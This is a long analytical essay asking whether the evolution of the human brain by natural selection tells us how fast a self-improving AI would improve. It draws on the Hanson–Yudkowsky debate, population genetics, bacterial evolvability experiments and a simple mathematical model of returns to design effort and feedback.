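# Hominid evolution as evidence about the intelligence explosion: why natural selection is not a reinvestment loop, and what the record can test

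## The intelligence explosion debate and the place of hominid evolution in it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating improvement in machine intelligence that would begin once machines became good enough at designing machines. The idea comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Nobody has a settled theory of how such a process would go, so people who argue about it look for evidence in older cases of growth, such as the world economy, the progress of computer chips and the evolution of the human brain. Human evolution has a special place among these cases because it produced human intelligence.

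### Good's argument and the question it leaves open

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version usually cited is the fuller one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

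Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the definition guarantees only the first round of improvement. A machine that is better than people at designing machines will produce an improved successor. Whether that successor can improve on itself by as much again, and how soon, depends on how hard the next improvement is. Some programs have improved themselves and then stopped. An optimising compiler, which rewrites other programs to run faster, can process its own code, but it gains speed only once. Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules, made a few useful changes to itself and then found no more.

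The open question is whether a mind can keep turning gains in ability into further gains at a rate that does not die away. A reinvestment loop is a process in which each gain in ability raises the rate or quality of the work that produces the next gain. The loop is called recursive self-improvement when the system being improved also does the improving. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the required condition the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Good assumed something like this without arguing for it.

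### The multiplication factor

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the question of an intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one.

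The length of a round matters as much as the size of k. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the breakdown of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which splitting atoms release at once, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

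Applied to minds, k stands for how much further improvement one unit of improvement brings about. Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument from uranium to intelligence, only a simple process to start from, and then sketches three cases:

- With k below one there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each improvement pays for a smaller one, and progress levels off however much effort goes in.
- With k slightly above one there is an "intelligence combustion". Machines add to growth the way people already do, by reinvesting what they produce, and the economy speeds up by degrees. No single machine contributes more than a small part of the total.
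- With prompt k well above one there is an intelligence explosion. A machine turns its gains into new gains quickly, for example by rewriting its own software, and does not have to wait for anyone to build new chip factories.

### The sceptic's claim

The argument that an intelligence explosion would fizzle starts from computer science, where steady gains in performance on many tasks require exponentially more computing. The number of possibilities to search grows enormously with the size of the problem, and searchers find the easy improvements first. If designing minds is like this, each equal increase in intelligence will take several times as much work as the one before.

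Yudkowsky writes the sceptic's claim as a logarithm. A machine that puts work w into improving itself gets back log(w). If it adds that return to its original effort, it next gets back log(w + log(w)), and so on. With 1,000 units of work and base-ten logarithms, the first return is 3. Adding that to the original effort gives log(1,003), or about 3.0013, and the round after that gives 3.0013 again, so reinvesting the returns has almost no effect. In such a world, a million copies of a brilliant scientist would accomplish only a little more than one copy.

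This sceptic is partly a composite. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length, though he remembered hearing, but not from whom, a version in which each linear gain in thinking takes exponentially more computer hardware. The worry is still reasonable, but how far it applies depends on the method of search. Brute-force chess programs need exponentially more computing time for steady gains in rank, while human players seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the hours they study. A designer that understood the structure of its problem might likewise make steady gains without exponentially more effort. Nobody could show in advance that a machine redesigning itself would be that kind of designer, so it was useful to examine a case in which intelligence had already increased.

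### The 2008 debate

The argument from human evolution developed in a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a research fellow at the same institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Most of the debate took place on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is the debate's slang for a sudden rise in a machine's ability.

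Yudkowsky published "Optimization and the Singularity" on 23 June 2008; the book reprints it as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". Hanson answered the same day. The main round of the debate ran through November and December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 10 November Hanson tried to summarise Yudkowsky's case, and in early December Yudkowsky set out the part about recursive self-improvement in full. The two debated in person in 2011. In *New report*, Yudkowsky described the 2013 report as a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the debate.

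Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky argued that growth would fizzle out. Hanson's work on an economy run by emulated human brains had led him to expect world output to take between a month and a year to double. They disagreed about where the growth would happen and how abrupt it would be. Yudkowsky argued that one machine, by improving itself, could go from below human ability to overwhelming superiority before anyone else caught up. Hanson thought improvement comes from many small innovations spread across many people and firms, so no single project gets far ahead of the others.

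One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to a dominant position. Hanson considered this about as good a historical test of a self-improving group as there is. Yudkowsky thought the self-improvement loop in Engelbart's case was too weak to count, because better tools did not change the brains of the people using them.

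In their exchange over the June essay, Yudkowsky and Hanson also differed over method, as they did in everything they said about evolution. Yudkowsky distinguished between the things that get designed in the history of life and technology and the process that designs them, and held that changes to the process matter most. Hanson treated this as a prediction and checked it against the past. He argued that the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry had each raised growth rates by a similar factor, and he did not believe that writing had caused farming or that scientific thinking had caused industry. If changes to the design process had not caused the big accelerations of the past, he asked, why expect the next such change to cause one? He added that being able to rewrite oneself does not guarantee the wisdom to do it usefully. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the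 essay, and that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how fast design proceeds.

### The answer from hominid evolution

Yudkowsky answered the sceptic in the June essay by pointing out that natural selection had worked on the human line with roughly constant force, and that it does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further step in intelligence. Five years later he made the same point using fossils, noting that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. A footnote calls this "incredibly oversimplified", and a later section of the report gives a longer version that reaches much the same conclusion.

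The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly six to seven million years ago, though some estimates fall well outside that range. (The debate calls the human side of the split "hominid"; biologists now say "hominin".) *Australopithecus*, a genus of upright walkers, appears in Africa a little over four million years ago with a brain of around 450 cubic centimetres, only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, which is about 400. *Homo erectus* appears about two million years ago. Its early members had brains of roughly 600 to 900 cubic centimetres, and many later ones exceeded 1,000. The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, and the brain of a living human averages around 1,350 cubic centimetres. These groups belong to a branching tree and could overlap in time. *Homo erectus* survived in Java until about 110,000 years ago, long after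 *Homo sapiens* had appeared elsewhere.

Yudkowsky used intervals of 3.2 million years for the first step and 1.8 million for the second, and took the human brain to be about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The dates above give intervals closer to 2.2 and 1.7 million years, and the ratio of brain sizes is closer to 3.5. The correction doesn't weaken the argument, because the second step is shorter on either set of figures. But as Yudkowsky himself points out, the intervals don't show how much ability each step added. If the first step added ten times as much as the second, returns could have fallen steeply even though the second step took less time.

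Taken alone, the evolutionary argument answers only the claim that self-improvement would fizzle out. It is evidence about how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains during hominid evolution. To argue for an explosion, Yudkowsky needs a second step, which he calls folding the curve in on itself. He compares it to a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, so that the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed were proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially. Natural selection improved hominid brains at a steady rate, whereas a machine that redesigned itself would improve faster as it became more capable.

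That second step is needed because human evolution was not itself an intelligence explosion of the kind in dispute. Natural selection improves brains through inherited variation and differences in reproduction, and cleverer hominids did not make it any better at doing so. No *Homo erectus* could examine the genes that built its cortex and correct them. The same process ran throughout hominid evolution, with no innovation on the scale of sexual reproduction, which did change how selection works but is far older than the mammals. Brains more than tripled in size and humans came to dominate the planet, but without a loop in which greater intelligence improved the process that produced it. People sometimes overlook this and describe the rise of humans as an intelligence explosion that has already happened, a claim Yudkowsky complained in 2008 of meeting often. Because the loop was missing, the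 millions of years that human evolution took are also no guide to how long a self-improving machine would need.

The lack of a reinvestment loop also makes the hominid record useful for estimating returns to design effort, meaning how much cognitive ability each further unit of effort produced. Design effort is the cumulative work of search and selection that goes into improving a design, and in human evolution natural selection supplied it. Steady progress means that further improvements got no harder to find if effort was constant, but much harder if effort kept doubling. If natural selection supplied effort at a constant rate, elapsed time can stand in for effort, and the fossils become a rough measurement of returns.

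The measurement is only as good as the assumption of a steady rate. Yudkowsky grants that selection on intelligence probably grew stronger over time, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their competition with each other depended on brains. He adds that this may have set up a positive feedback. If selection did grow stronger, the later part of the record contains more design effort than its length in years suggests, and the returns on that effort were lower than they appear from the dates.

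## How natural selection improves brains without using them

Natural selection is simple enough that population geneticists can estimate how fast it works from a few quantities, such as population size and the supply of useful mutations. A more intelligent animal could speed up its lineage's evolution only by changing one of these quantities, so they are the places to look for a reinvestment loop in hominid evolution.

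### One improvement from start to finish

An improvement to a hominid brain begins as a copying mistake. When the cells that produce eggs and sperm copy their DNA, they occasionally miscopy a letter, or duplicate or drop a stretch. Most of these mistakes have no effect or do harm. A few alter the way the brain grows, perhaps by letting the cells that build the cortex divide for slightly longer, and a few of those give the bearer a more useful brain. The parents' intelligence has no influence on which mistakes occur. A brain stores what it has learned in the connections between its neurons, and nothing carries that information back into the genes.

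If the better brain helps its owner raise more children, selection can act on it. The selection coefficient, s, measures the advantage. Bearers of a variant with an s of 0.03 leave on average 1.03 times as many offspring as everyone else. Even so, a new variant with this advantage will probably vanish. In a stable population the average person has two surviving children, so the first carrier can expect 2.06. Each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant, so the expected number of copies in the next generation is 1.03. But if family sizes vary at random around the average, there is about a 36% chance that the first carrier passes on no copy, and any copy passed on has about the same chance of leaving none in the generation after.

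The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new variant with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of reaching fixation, the point at which every member of the population carries it. A mutation with a 3% advantage therefore has about a 6% chance of fixation, and about 94 out of 100 such mutations disappear. Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) uses this example and describes 3% as a large advantage for a mutation. The approximation holds for a single new copy in a large population of steady size, with random mating and ordinary random variation in family size. It also requires s to be small but well above 1/N, where N is the population size, because chance outweighs weaker advantages.

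Once a variant is common enough to escape accidental loss, its spread is fairly predictable. Selection multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s in every generation. To get from one carrier in the population to one non-carrier, the ratio has to rise from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N². At a growth rate of s this takes ln(N²)/s generations, which is the same as

2 ln(N) / s.

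With a 3% advantage, fixation takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000 and about 875 in a population of 500,000. Making the population five times as large adds only 107 generations, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size. Cutting the advantage from 3% to 1% triples the time. The formula assumes that the advantage stays the same throughout, and it counts one copy of the gene per individual. People have two, but counting both would add only 46 generations to either figure. A variant that helps only those who have two copies would take far longer to start spreading.

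The wait for the right mutation can be longer than the time that mutation then takes to spread. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation. In a population of a million, a particular mutation then appears about once in a hundred generations, and each time it has a 6% chance of spreading. On average, it takes about 1,700 generations for a copy that will spread to appear, and about 920 more for that copy to reach everyone. Evolution is faster than this only because many different mutations can be useful and many can spread at the same time.

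Some improvements can't easily spread until others have. Suppose variant B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also carry variant A. While 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once everyone carries A, B's chance rises to 10%. Machinery whose parts depend on one another therefore has to accumulate in layers, at perhaps a thousand generations per layer. Stronger selection on brains, as Yudkowsky notes in the 2013 report, can speed up each layer and let more independent changes spread at the same time, but A still has to become common before B is likely to spread.

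### The rate of improvement, term by term

The same quantities give the overall speed of adaptation. Let U be the number of new beneficial mutations per copy of the genome per generation. A population of N individuals has 2N copies of the genome, so 2NU beneficial mutations arise in each generation. Multiplying by the fixation probability of 2s gives 4NUs mutations per generation that will eventually spread to everyone. If each of them raises average fitness by s, then fitness rises in each generation by about

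4 · N · U · s².

(If two copies of a variant help twice as much as one, the 4 becomes an 8, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Nobody has measured U for hominid brains. If, for illustration, U is one in a million, N is 100,000 and s is 1%, a successful mutation arises about every 250 generations. Each takes about 2,300 generations to spread, so around nine are spreading at any one time. Doubling N or U would double the rate of progress. Doubling s would quadruple it, because stronger mutations are more likely to survive and bring a larger benefit when they do.

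The equation describes an idealised population. If a few individuals have most of the children, or if numbers crash from time to time, N must be the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. Estimates of the long-term effective size for human ancestors are around 10,000, a hundredth of the million people Yudkowsky assumes for hunter-gatherer times. The equation also assumes that beneficial mutations do not interfere with each other. It measures fitness, which is broader than intelligence, so a mutation that protects against malaria counts in the same way as one that improves memory.

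Greater intelligence can affect U only indirectly. However clever hominids became, they could not use foresight to make useful mutations occur more often or steer them towards the genes that needed work. But whether a mutation is beneficial depends on the animal in which it occurs. Finer control of the tongue, for example, helps an ape that already communicates in some detail more than one that has nothing to communicate. Earlier gains can make later ones possible in this way, or they can use up the easy ones. Both effects change how much there is to find, so they concern the returns to design effort.

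The equation gives times in generations, but geologists date fossils in years, so comparing the two requires knowing how long a generation lasts. Larger brains probably slowed evolution by lengthening generations. A large brain takes a long time to grow and train, and primates with larger brains tend to mature later. Estimates based on parents' ages put the average generation at about 29 years in humans and about 25 in chimpanzees. The table converts three fixation times into years using each generation length.

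| Advantage (s) | Population (N) | Generations to fixation | Years at 25 per generation | Years at 29 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100,000 | 768 | 19,200 | 22,300 |
| 3% | 500,000 | 875 | 21,900 | 25,400 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2,763 | 69,100 | 80,100 |

If nothing else differs, evolution runs about 14% slower per year with human generation lengths than with chimpanzee ones. Older fathers pass on more new mutations, which makes up for part of the loss. Nobody knows how old parents were in the common ancestor of the two species, but if they were about as old as chimpanzee parents are, the growth of the brain slightly slowed its own further evolution.

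A reinvestment loop could have existed only through the two remaining terms, s and N. Intelligence could have raised s if hominids increasingly used their brains to compete, for instance for mates or allies, and it could have raised N if tools and shared knowledge allowed more people to survive. We cannot tell from the equation how strong any such loop was.

### The engineer and the two levels

An engineer would change nearly every part of this process. Engineers choose which changes to try, so they depend less on luck to find good ones. They can keep a change that works, whereas selection loses a 3% improvement 94% of the time. They can copy it into every machine within hours, while a gene spreads only as fast as its carriers have children. They can also add a part that is useless now because another part they plan to add later will need it. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*,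 Yudkowsky observes that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

These differences make engineering faster than natural selection, but a reinvestment loop also requires the results to improve the designer. A programmer who writes a better debugging tool can use it to debug later programs, including the next version of the tool. But Yudkowsky writes that natural selection, after producing *Homo erectus*, "was not then using *Homo erectus*-level intelligence to consider future DNA modifications".

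The remark about *Homo erectus* comes from a discussion of how capable an AI would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so Yudkowsky thinks an AI might need to be only somewhat more intelligent than natural selection to design something significantly better than itself. But he also allows that an AI might be unable to improve itself until it could do real computer science, just as mice might do little better than chance at modifying mice. A reinvestment loop requires both access to the design and enough understanding to improve it. *Homo erectus* had neither, so we can't learn from its history how much understanding would be enough.

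In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky called designed things, such as cats and butterflies, the object level and the process that designs them the meta level. In biology, the meta level consists of mutation, recombination and differences in reproduction. A cat is far more complicated than the process that produced it. Its brain learns throughout its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies and adds nothing to the design of later cats. Humans do accumulate learning through language and writing, but for almost all of human history this happened outside the genome and did not change the basic design of the brain.

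Yudkowsky accepts that evolution builds on its own results. Each adaptation can make others possible, and this alone can accelerate progress. He places this acceleration at the object level because mutation and selection still work the same way, but on better material.

The line between the levels is hard to draw for selection itself. The animals that an individual competes with, mates with and hunts are products of evolution, and they also do much of the selecting. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) argues more generally that variation, selection and inheritance all change over evolutionary time, because evolved patterns of development, ecology and reproduction determine how each of them operates. On this account, evolution is self-referential, and standard theory is poorly equipped to describe it. If that is right, a sharp division between a fixed process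 and its changing products is at best an approximation, and the useful question is how accurate it is for hominid brains.

### When evolution improved its own process

Yudkowsky concedes that some products of evolution improved the process. His examples are DNA, cells and sexual recombination. DNA separated the storage of information from the machinery that does the work, so organisms could copy the information accurately whatever it was for. Cells kept genes together with the molecules they produced. Before that, a gene that made something useful would have shared the benefit with whatever was floating nearby. He regards these innovations as simple enough that a good programmer might think of them in the first ten minutes of a project, but they were important enough that biologists divide the history of life by them.

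Sex can combine beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals. In the example above, nine such mutations were spreading at once. If the population reproduced by cloning, the carriers' descendants would compete, one line would win, and the other improvements would be lost unless they arose again within the winning line. Recombination lets all nine end up in the same genome. It also separates good mutations from harmful ones beside them. The simple equation adds up the gains from separate mutations as though they did not interfere, and sex makes this approximately true. Sex is an improvement at the meta level, but hominids inherited it unchanged.

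Evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation, is a harder case because it could in principle have changed at any time. A mutation's effect depends on how an animal develops, which past selection has shaped. Watson gives the example of an animal's legs in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* If the front and hind legs vary independently, a taller animal needs several separate mutations, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off. If a single mutation lengthens all four legs, height can increase in one step. Random mutation can change how closely the legs vary together, and once selection has favoured a useful arrangement, later adaptation becomes easier.

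Watson and Szathmáry (2016) propose in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that natural selection resembles learning closely enough for the mathematics of learning theory to apply. An artificial neural network learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between its units in whatever direction increases reward. Genes also form a network, in which they switch one another on and off, and selection alters these connections in whatever direction increases fitness. Neither process requires foresight. A neural network trained on past examples can still do well on a new one if it has learned what the examples have in common. Watson and Szathmáry suggest that a network of genes shaped by past environments can likewise do well in a new one, which might explain how selection produces designs that seem intelligent.

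The analogy extends to a weakness of learning systems, which can fit past examples so closely that they handle new ones badly. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) describes simulations in which gene networks had the same problem when development became too rigidly adapted to past conditions. Noisy environments helped, as did a penalty for each regulatory connection, much as noise and penalties for complexity help in machine learning. But these simulations show only what could happen. A year before the 2016 paper, Watson and colleagues had acknowledged that biologists could not agree on whether selection systematically improves evolvability. Unless some higher-level process favours lineages that adapt well, evolved patterns of development seem as likely to obstruct later adaptation as to help it.

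Evolvability is hard to select for partly because its benefits come later, while selection acts on current differences in reproduction. Wagner (2022) called selection for evolvability indirect, or second-order, and complained that there was still little experimental evidence about it. A three-year experiment with bacteria has since supplied some.

### Bacteria that evolved to evolve

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey worked with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that takes two forms in a tube of still broth. One form overproduces cellulose and builds a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. The other makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. In the experiment, a cell's descendants could switch forms only by mutation. The researchers ran four populations of eight lineages each. Each lineage had six days to produce the form without cellulose,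 then three days to produce the mat-building form again, and the cycle then repeated. Every round started from a single colony, so the required mutation had to arise afresh each time. When a lineage failed, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

One population died out at the 48th switch. Two others became better at switching by losing the function of DNA repair genes, which raised their mutation rates across the whole genome by about 300 and 350 times. The fourth lasted for 80 switches, or 720 days of growth, and its mutation rate rose in only one place. The researchers identified 548 mutational events in 84 genes in this population. One regulatory gene came to dominate, accounting for 306 of the 520 switches between forms. In 186 of those, the mutation added or removed copies of a seven-letter sequence.

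Where a short sequence repeats, the two strands of DNA can separate and rejoin one repeat out of place, so the cell adds or drops a repeat when it copies the gene. An extra repeat garbles the rest of the gene and turns it off, and another slip can turn it back on. Slips become more likely as the number of repeats grows. With six copies of the sequence, the gene mutated this way about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestral bacteria. As lineages came to rely on the repeats, the share that died out at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

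In a follow-up, Barnett and colleagues founded 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy. They cut the population size thirtyfold and allowed only a day for each switch. Every lineage that made the first switch by dropping its extra copy died out at the next. The survivors came from lineages that had instead gained three more copies. After ten switches, they carried eight extra copies on average, and some carried sixteen.

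Each mutation in the bacteria spread because it helped the cells that carried it at the time. Some of these mutations also happened to make the gene easier to switch, and lineages that had them outlasted lineages that had solved the same problem in other ways. A Max Planck Society press release, *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), presents the work as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight, but the researchers describe selection as blind and say that the evolved bacteria only appear to anticipate change.

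The experiment shows that selection can direct mutation towards useful outcomes. This is a change at the meta level, and it would appear in the rate equation as a rise in U. But it depended on unusual conditions: the same two demands kept recurring, and whole lineages failed often enough for better ones to replace them. Barnett and colleagues call their set-up contrived and think such strict conditions are uncommon in nature, though bacteria that must keep evading an immune system come close to them. Hominid brains, by contrast, mostly grew in one direction over a few hundred thousand generations, rather than switching between two forms.

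Sex also makes it harder for selection to favor the kind of evolvability seen in bacteria. When bacteria reproduce by cloning, a gene that raises the mutation rate across the genome stays with the good mutations it causes and spreads with them, but in a sexual population recombination soon separates them. Even in bacteria the benefit can be temporary. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that six of twelve *E. coli* populations in a long-running experiment evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original. Most of these lineages later evolved lower rates.

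Even if hominids did become more evolvable, the resulting feedback loop would have run through the genes that control development, and an individual's ability to reason or remember would have made no difference to it. The same kind of change could occur in a lineage of shellfish. Evolvability therefore does not support the idea that intelligence improved the process that produced it. Greater evolvability would instead cast doubt on the assumption that natural selection supplied design effort at a steady rate.

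### How constant the process was among mammals

In *Life's Story Continues*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that brains had become more sophisticated over a long stretch of evolution and "that didn't change the nature of evolution". The basic mechanism of evolution in mammals, at least, supports this. Humans and mice both have two copies of most genes, shuffle them when they make eggs and sperm, and inherit nothing their parents learned except by being taught. Brains grew many times larger in some mammal lineages without adding a new way of producing or transmitting genetic variation.

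Mutation and recombination rates did change. Comparing the genomes of parents and children gives a human mutation rate of about 1.2 per 100 million DNA letters per generation, more than twice the rate in mice. Human chromosomes also recombine about twice as often as mouse chromosomes per length of DNA. But mice can breed within a few months of birth, so they go through many more rounds of mutation and selection in a century. Large mammals also tend to have smaller populations. If the small early ancestors of primates bred as quickly as small mammals do today, the average generation in our lineage has grown from about a year to more than 25 years, and natural selection has become much slower when measured in years.

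So Yudkowsky's claim is right about the kind of process at work, but wrong if it means that the process kept the same pace. None of the changes in pace looks like a return on intelligence, and the largest was a slowdown. Within the hominid line, the effect of longer generations is small, about a seventh if the chimpanzee figure is a fair guide to the common ancestor, and it works against any increase in the strength of selection. If selection on brains stayed equally strong per generation, design effort per year was slightly lower in the later part of the fossil record than in the earlier part.

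Readers of the post raised two objections, the Baldwin effect and sexual selection. The Baldwin effect is the influence of learning on genetic evolution. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive long enough for selection to favour genes that make the behaviour easier to acquire, or eventually automatic. Learning can therefore steer evolution towards designs it would otherwise have missed. It does so by changing which variants have an advantage and how large that advantage is, so, like mate choice, it is one way brains might have altered s. Neither process helps an animal produce better mutations. One commenter considered sexual selection both a meta-level change and a product of brains, which again shows that the boundary becomes unclear once animals do the selecting.

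### Genetic evolution as recursive self-improvement

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, appears to contradict the whole argument because it lists genetic evolution as a form of recursive improvement. It divides recursive self-improvement into three mechanisms and matches each to a process in human evolution. Genetic improvement operates on the instructions for building a system, which are DNA in humans and code and hardware designs in AI. Memetic improvement operates through reusable products of thought, such as textbooks, proofs and training data. Cooperative improvement comes from specialisation and the division of labour. The report describes these three processes as the main drivers of human cognitive ability.

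The two accounts still agree on most of the facts. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems, unlike humans, have rapid and fine-grained access to their own "genetic" setup, so genetic change might contribute much more to the improvement of AI than it has to human intelligence since *Homo sapiens* appeared. They give culture the larger role in recent human history because genetic evolution is slow. They never propose that early humans used their intelligence to improve their own genes. In a footnote, they explain that they mean "self" in a purely structural sense.

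The disagreement is mainly about definitions. Genewein and colleagues classify improvements by what changes: the underlying design, the stock of knowledge or the organisation of a group. Yudkowsky distinguishes them by what causes the change. A mutation that improves the hominid brain changes the underlying design, so it belongs in the genetic category. It would be part of a reinvestment loop only if the better brain also made the next improvement come sooner or turn out better.

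The general definition given by Genewein and colleagues requires AI systems to contribute to AI research that produces better systems, which then contribute more. Applying that definition literally to hominid genes would mean claiming that smarter hominids evolved faster because they were smarter. Genewein and colleagues offer no evidence for that claim and don't need any, since they use human evolution only to sort methods for improving AI.

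Yudkowsky's vocabulary was once closer to theirs. A passage of his, discussed in the SL4 mailing list message *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, describes hominid evolution as a "weakly self-improving" process, in which a constant external process acts on a pool of genes. In that usage, natural selection on hominids was a kind of self-improvement, and "weakly" meant that the improvements never changed the process that produced them.

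## Separating returns to design effort from feedback: the mathematics

Steady progress in a lineage could come from constant effort with constant returns, or from effort that rises with ability but has falling returns. A two-parameter model shows how much this difference matters for predictions about self-improving machines.

### A model with two parameters

Let E be the cumulative design effort that has gone into a mind, and let I be its ability. The parameter a describes the returns to design effort:

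I = E^a

If a is 1, twice the total effort gives twice the ability. If a is 1/2, doubling ability takes four times the total effort. The other parameter, b, is the feedback strength, and it sets how fast new effort arrives:

dE/dt = I^b

If b is 0, effort arrives at the same rate no matter how able the mind becomes, which is roughly what Yudkowsky assumes about natural selection. If b is 1, a mind twice as able attracts or supplies effort twice as fast. For simplicity, E and I both start at 1.

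Without feedback, effort E at time t is 1 + t, and ability is (1 + t)^a. Ability plotted against time then has the same shape as ability plotted against effort, so dated fossils would trace the returns curve directly.

With feedback, substituting the first equation into the second gives dE/dt = E^(ab), so the kind of growth depends only on the product ab. The time each doubling of ability takes shows why. Each doubling needs 2^(1/a) times as much new effort as the one before, but the effort arrives 2^b times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/a − b) times as long.

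- If ab is below 1, doublings take longer and longer. Ability grows as a power of time, and the formula is I = [1 + (1 − ab)t]^(a/(1 − ab)).
- If ab equals 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential, with I = e^(at).
- If ab is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed factor, and ability becomes infinite at t = 1/(ab − 1). With a = 1 and b = 2, for example, ability is 2 at time 0.5, 4 at time 0.75 and 8 at time 0.875, and it becomes infinite at time 1.

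Real ability would hit a limit before becoming infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that a process with separate generations can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generations shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generations stay the same length, ability still grows faster than any exponential when ab is above 1, but it stays finite. Hominid generations probably got longer, so the infinite case never applied to them.

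The sceptic's logarithmic case, I = ln E, needs a separate equation because ln E grows more slowly than E^a for any positive a. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the total effort required by about 2.7. Starting from an ability of 1, ability reaches 13.8 after a million units of time if effort is constant, and about 16.6 with reinvestment at b = 1. Total effort is then fifteen times as large with reinvestment, and ability is a fifth higher.

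Economists use nearly the same model for technology. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) applies an equation from growth theory to AI systems that do software research. In this equation, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the returns to adding research labour. If the labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software, a is 1/β and b is λ. The condition for runaway growth is then λ > β, or equivalently ab > 1.

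### One record, many explanations

Suppose the fossils showed ability rising in a straight line over time. Constant returns without feedback (a = 1, b = 0) would produce that line, but so would sharply diminishing returns with feedback (a = 1/2, b = 1), because the exponent a/(1 − ab) is 1 in both cases. We couldn't tell these cases apart from the fossils and their dates, even though a tenfold rise in ability would take a tenfold rise in total effort without feedback and a hundredfold rise with it.

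In the world with constant returns, the ability of a self-improving machine with b = 1 grows exponentially and passes 1,000 after 6.9 units of time. In the world where a is 1/2, its ability is 1 + t/2, so it takes 1,998 units to reach 1,000. This growth is linear, like the hominids', because the machine's feedback is no stronger than theirs was. Overlooking a feedback loop in the past therefore makes returns look better than they were and a future loop look more powerful than it would be.

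More generally, if ability has grown as time to the power p, then for any past feedback b there is a value of a that fits:

a = p / (1 + pb)

The table applies this to a straight-line record.

| Returns (a) | Past feedback (b) | Past growth | Machine with b = 1 | Machine with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Linear | Exponential | Infinite in finite time |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | Linear | Quadratic | Infinite in finite time |
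| 1/2 | 1 | Linear | Linear | Exponential |
| 1/3 | 2 | Linear | Square root of time | Linear |

The formula also shows how much stronger the machine's feedback must be for exponential growth. Its growth is exponential if its b exceeds the past b by 1/p, and faster than exponential if the gap is wider. If the record is a straight line, the gap must be at least 1. If the record grew as the square of time, a gap of 1/2 would be enough.

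If brain volume can stand in for ability, two rough calculations show what values of b might mean for hominids. If larger brains only lengthened generations from the chimpanzee figure to the human one, b would be about −0.12, and a straight-line record would imply slightly increasing returns, with a at 1.13. If larger brains also doubled the advantage that a given brain improvement conferred, successful mutations would arise twice as often, which by itself would put b at 0.55 and a at 0.64. Nobody has measured such a doubling, but it would be modest compared with the range of selection coefficients biologists consider plausible.

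If an outside cause, such as a less stable climate, strengthened selection, it would distort the estimate of a in the same way, even though it isn't feedback. Yudkowsky pointed out in his debate with Hanson that the more of the variation in breeding success one trait accounts for, the less other traits can account for. This kind of feedback could therefore have strengthened selection on brains for a while, but not indefinitely.

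The same ambiguity arises with machines. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with separate terms for baseline productivity, the growing difficulty of the frontier and delayed feedback from better AI. In that model, a loop can amplify its own gains only if the feedback outweighs the loss of productivity as research gets harder. The speed of progress alone cannot show whether this is happening, because heavy outside effort can produce fast progress without a loop, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining may still be slow.

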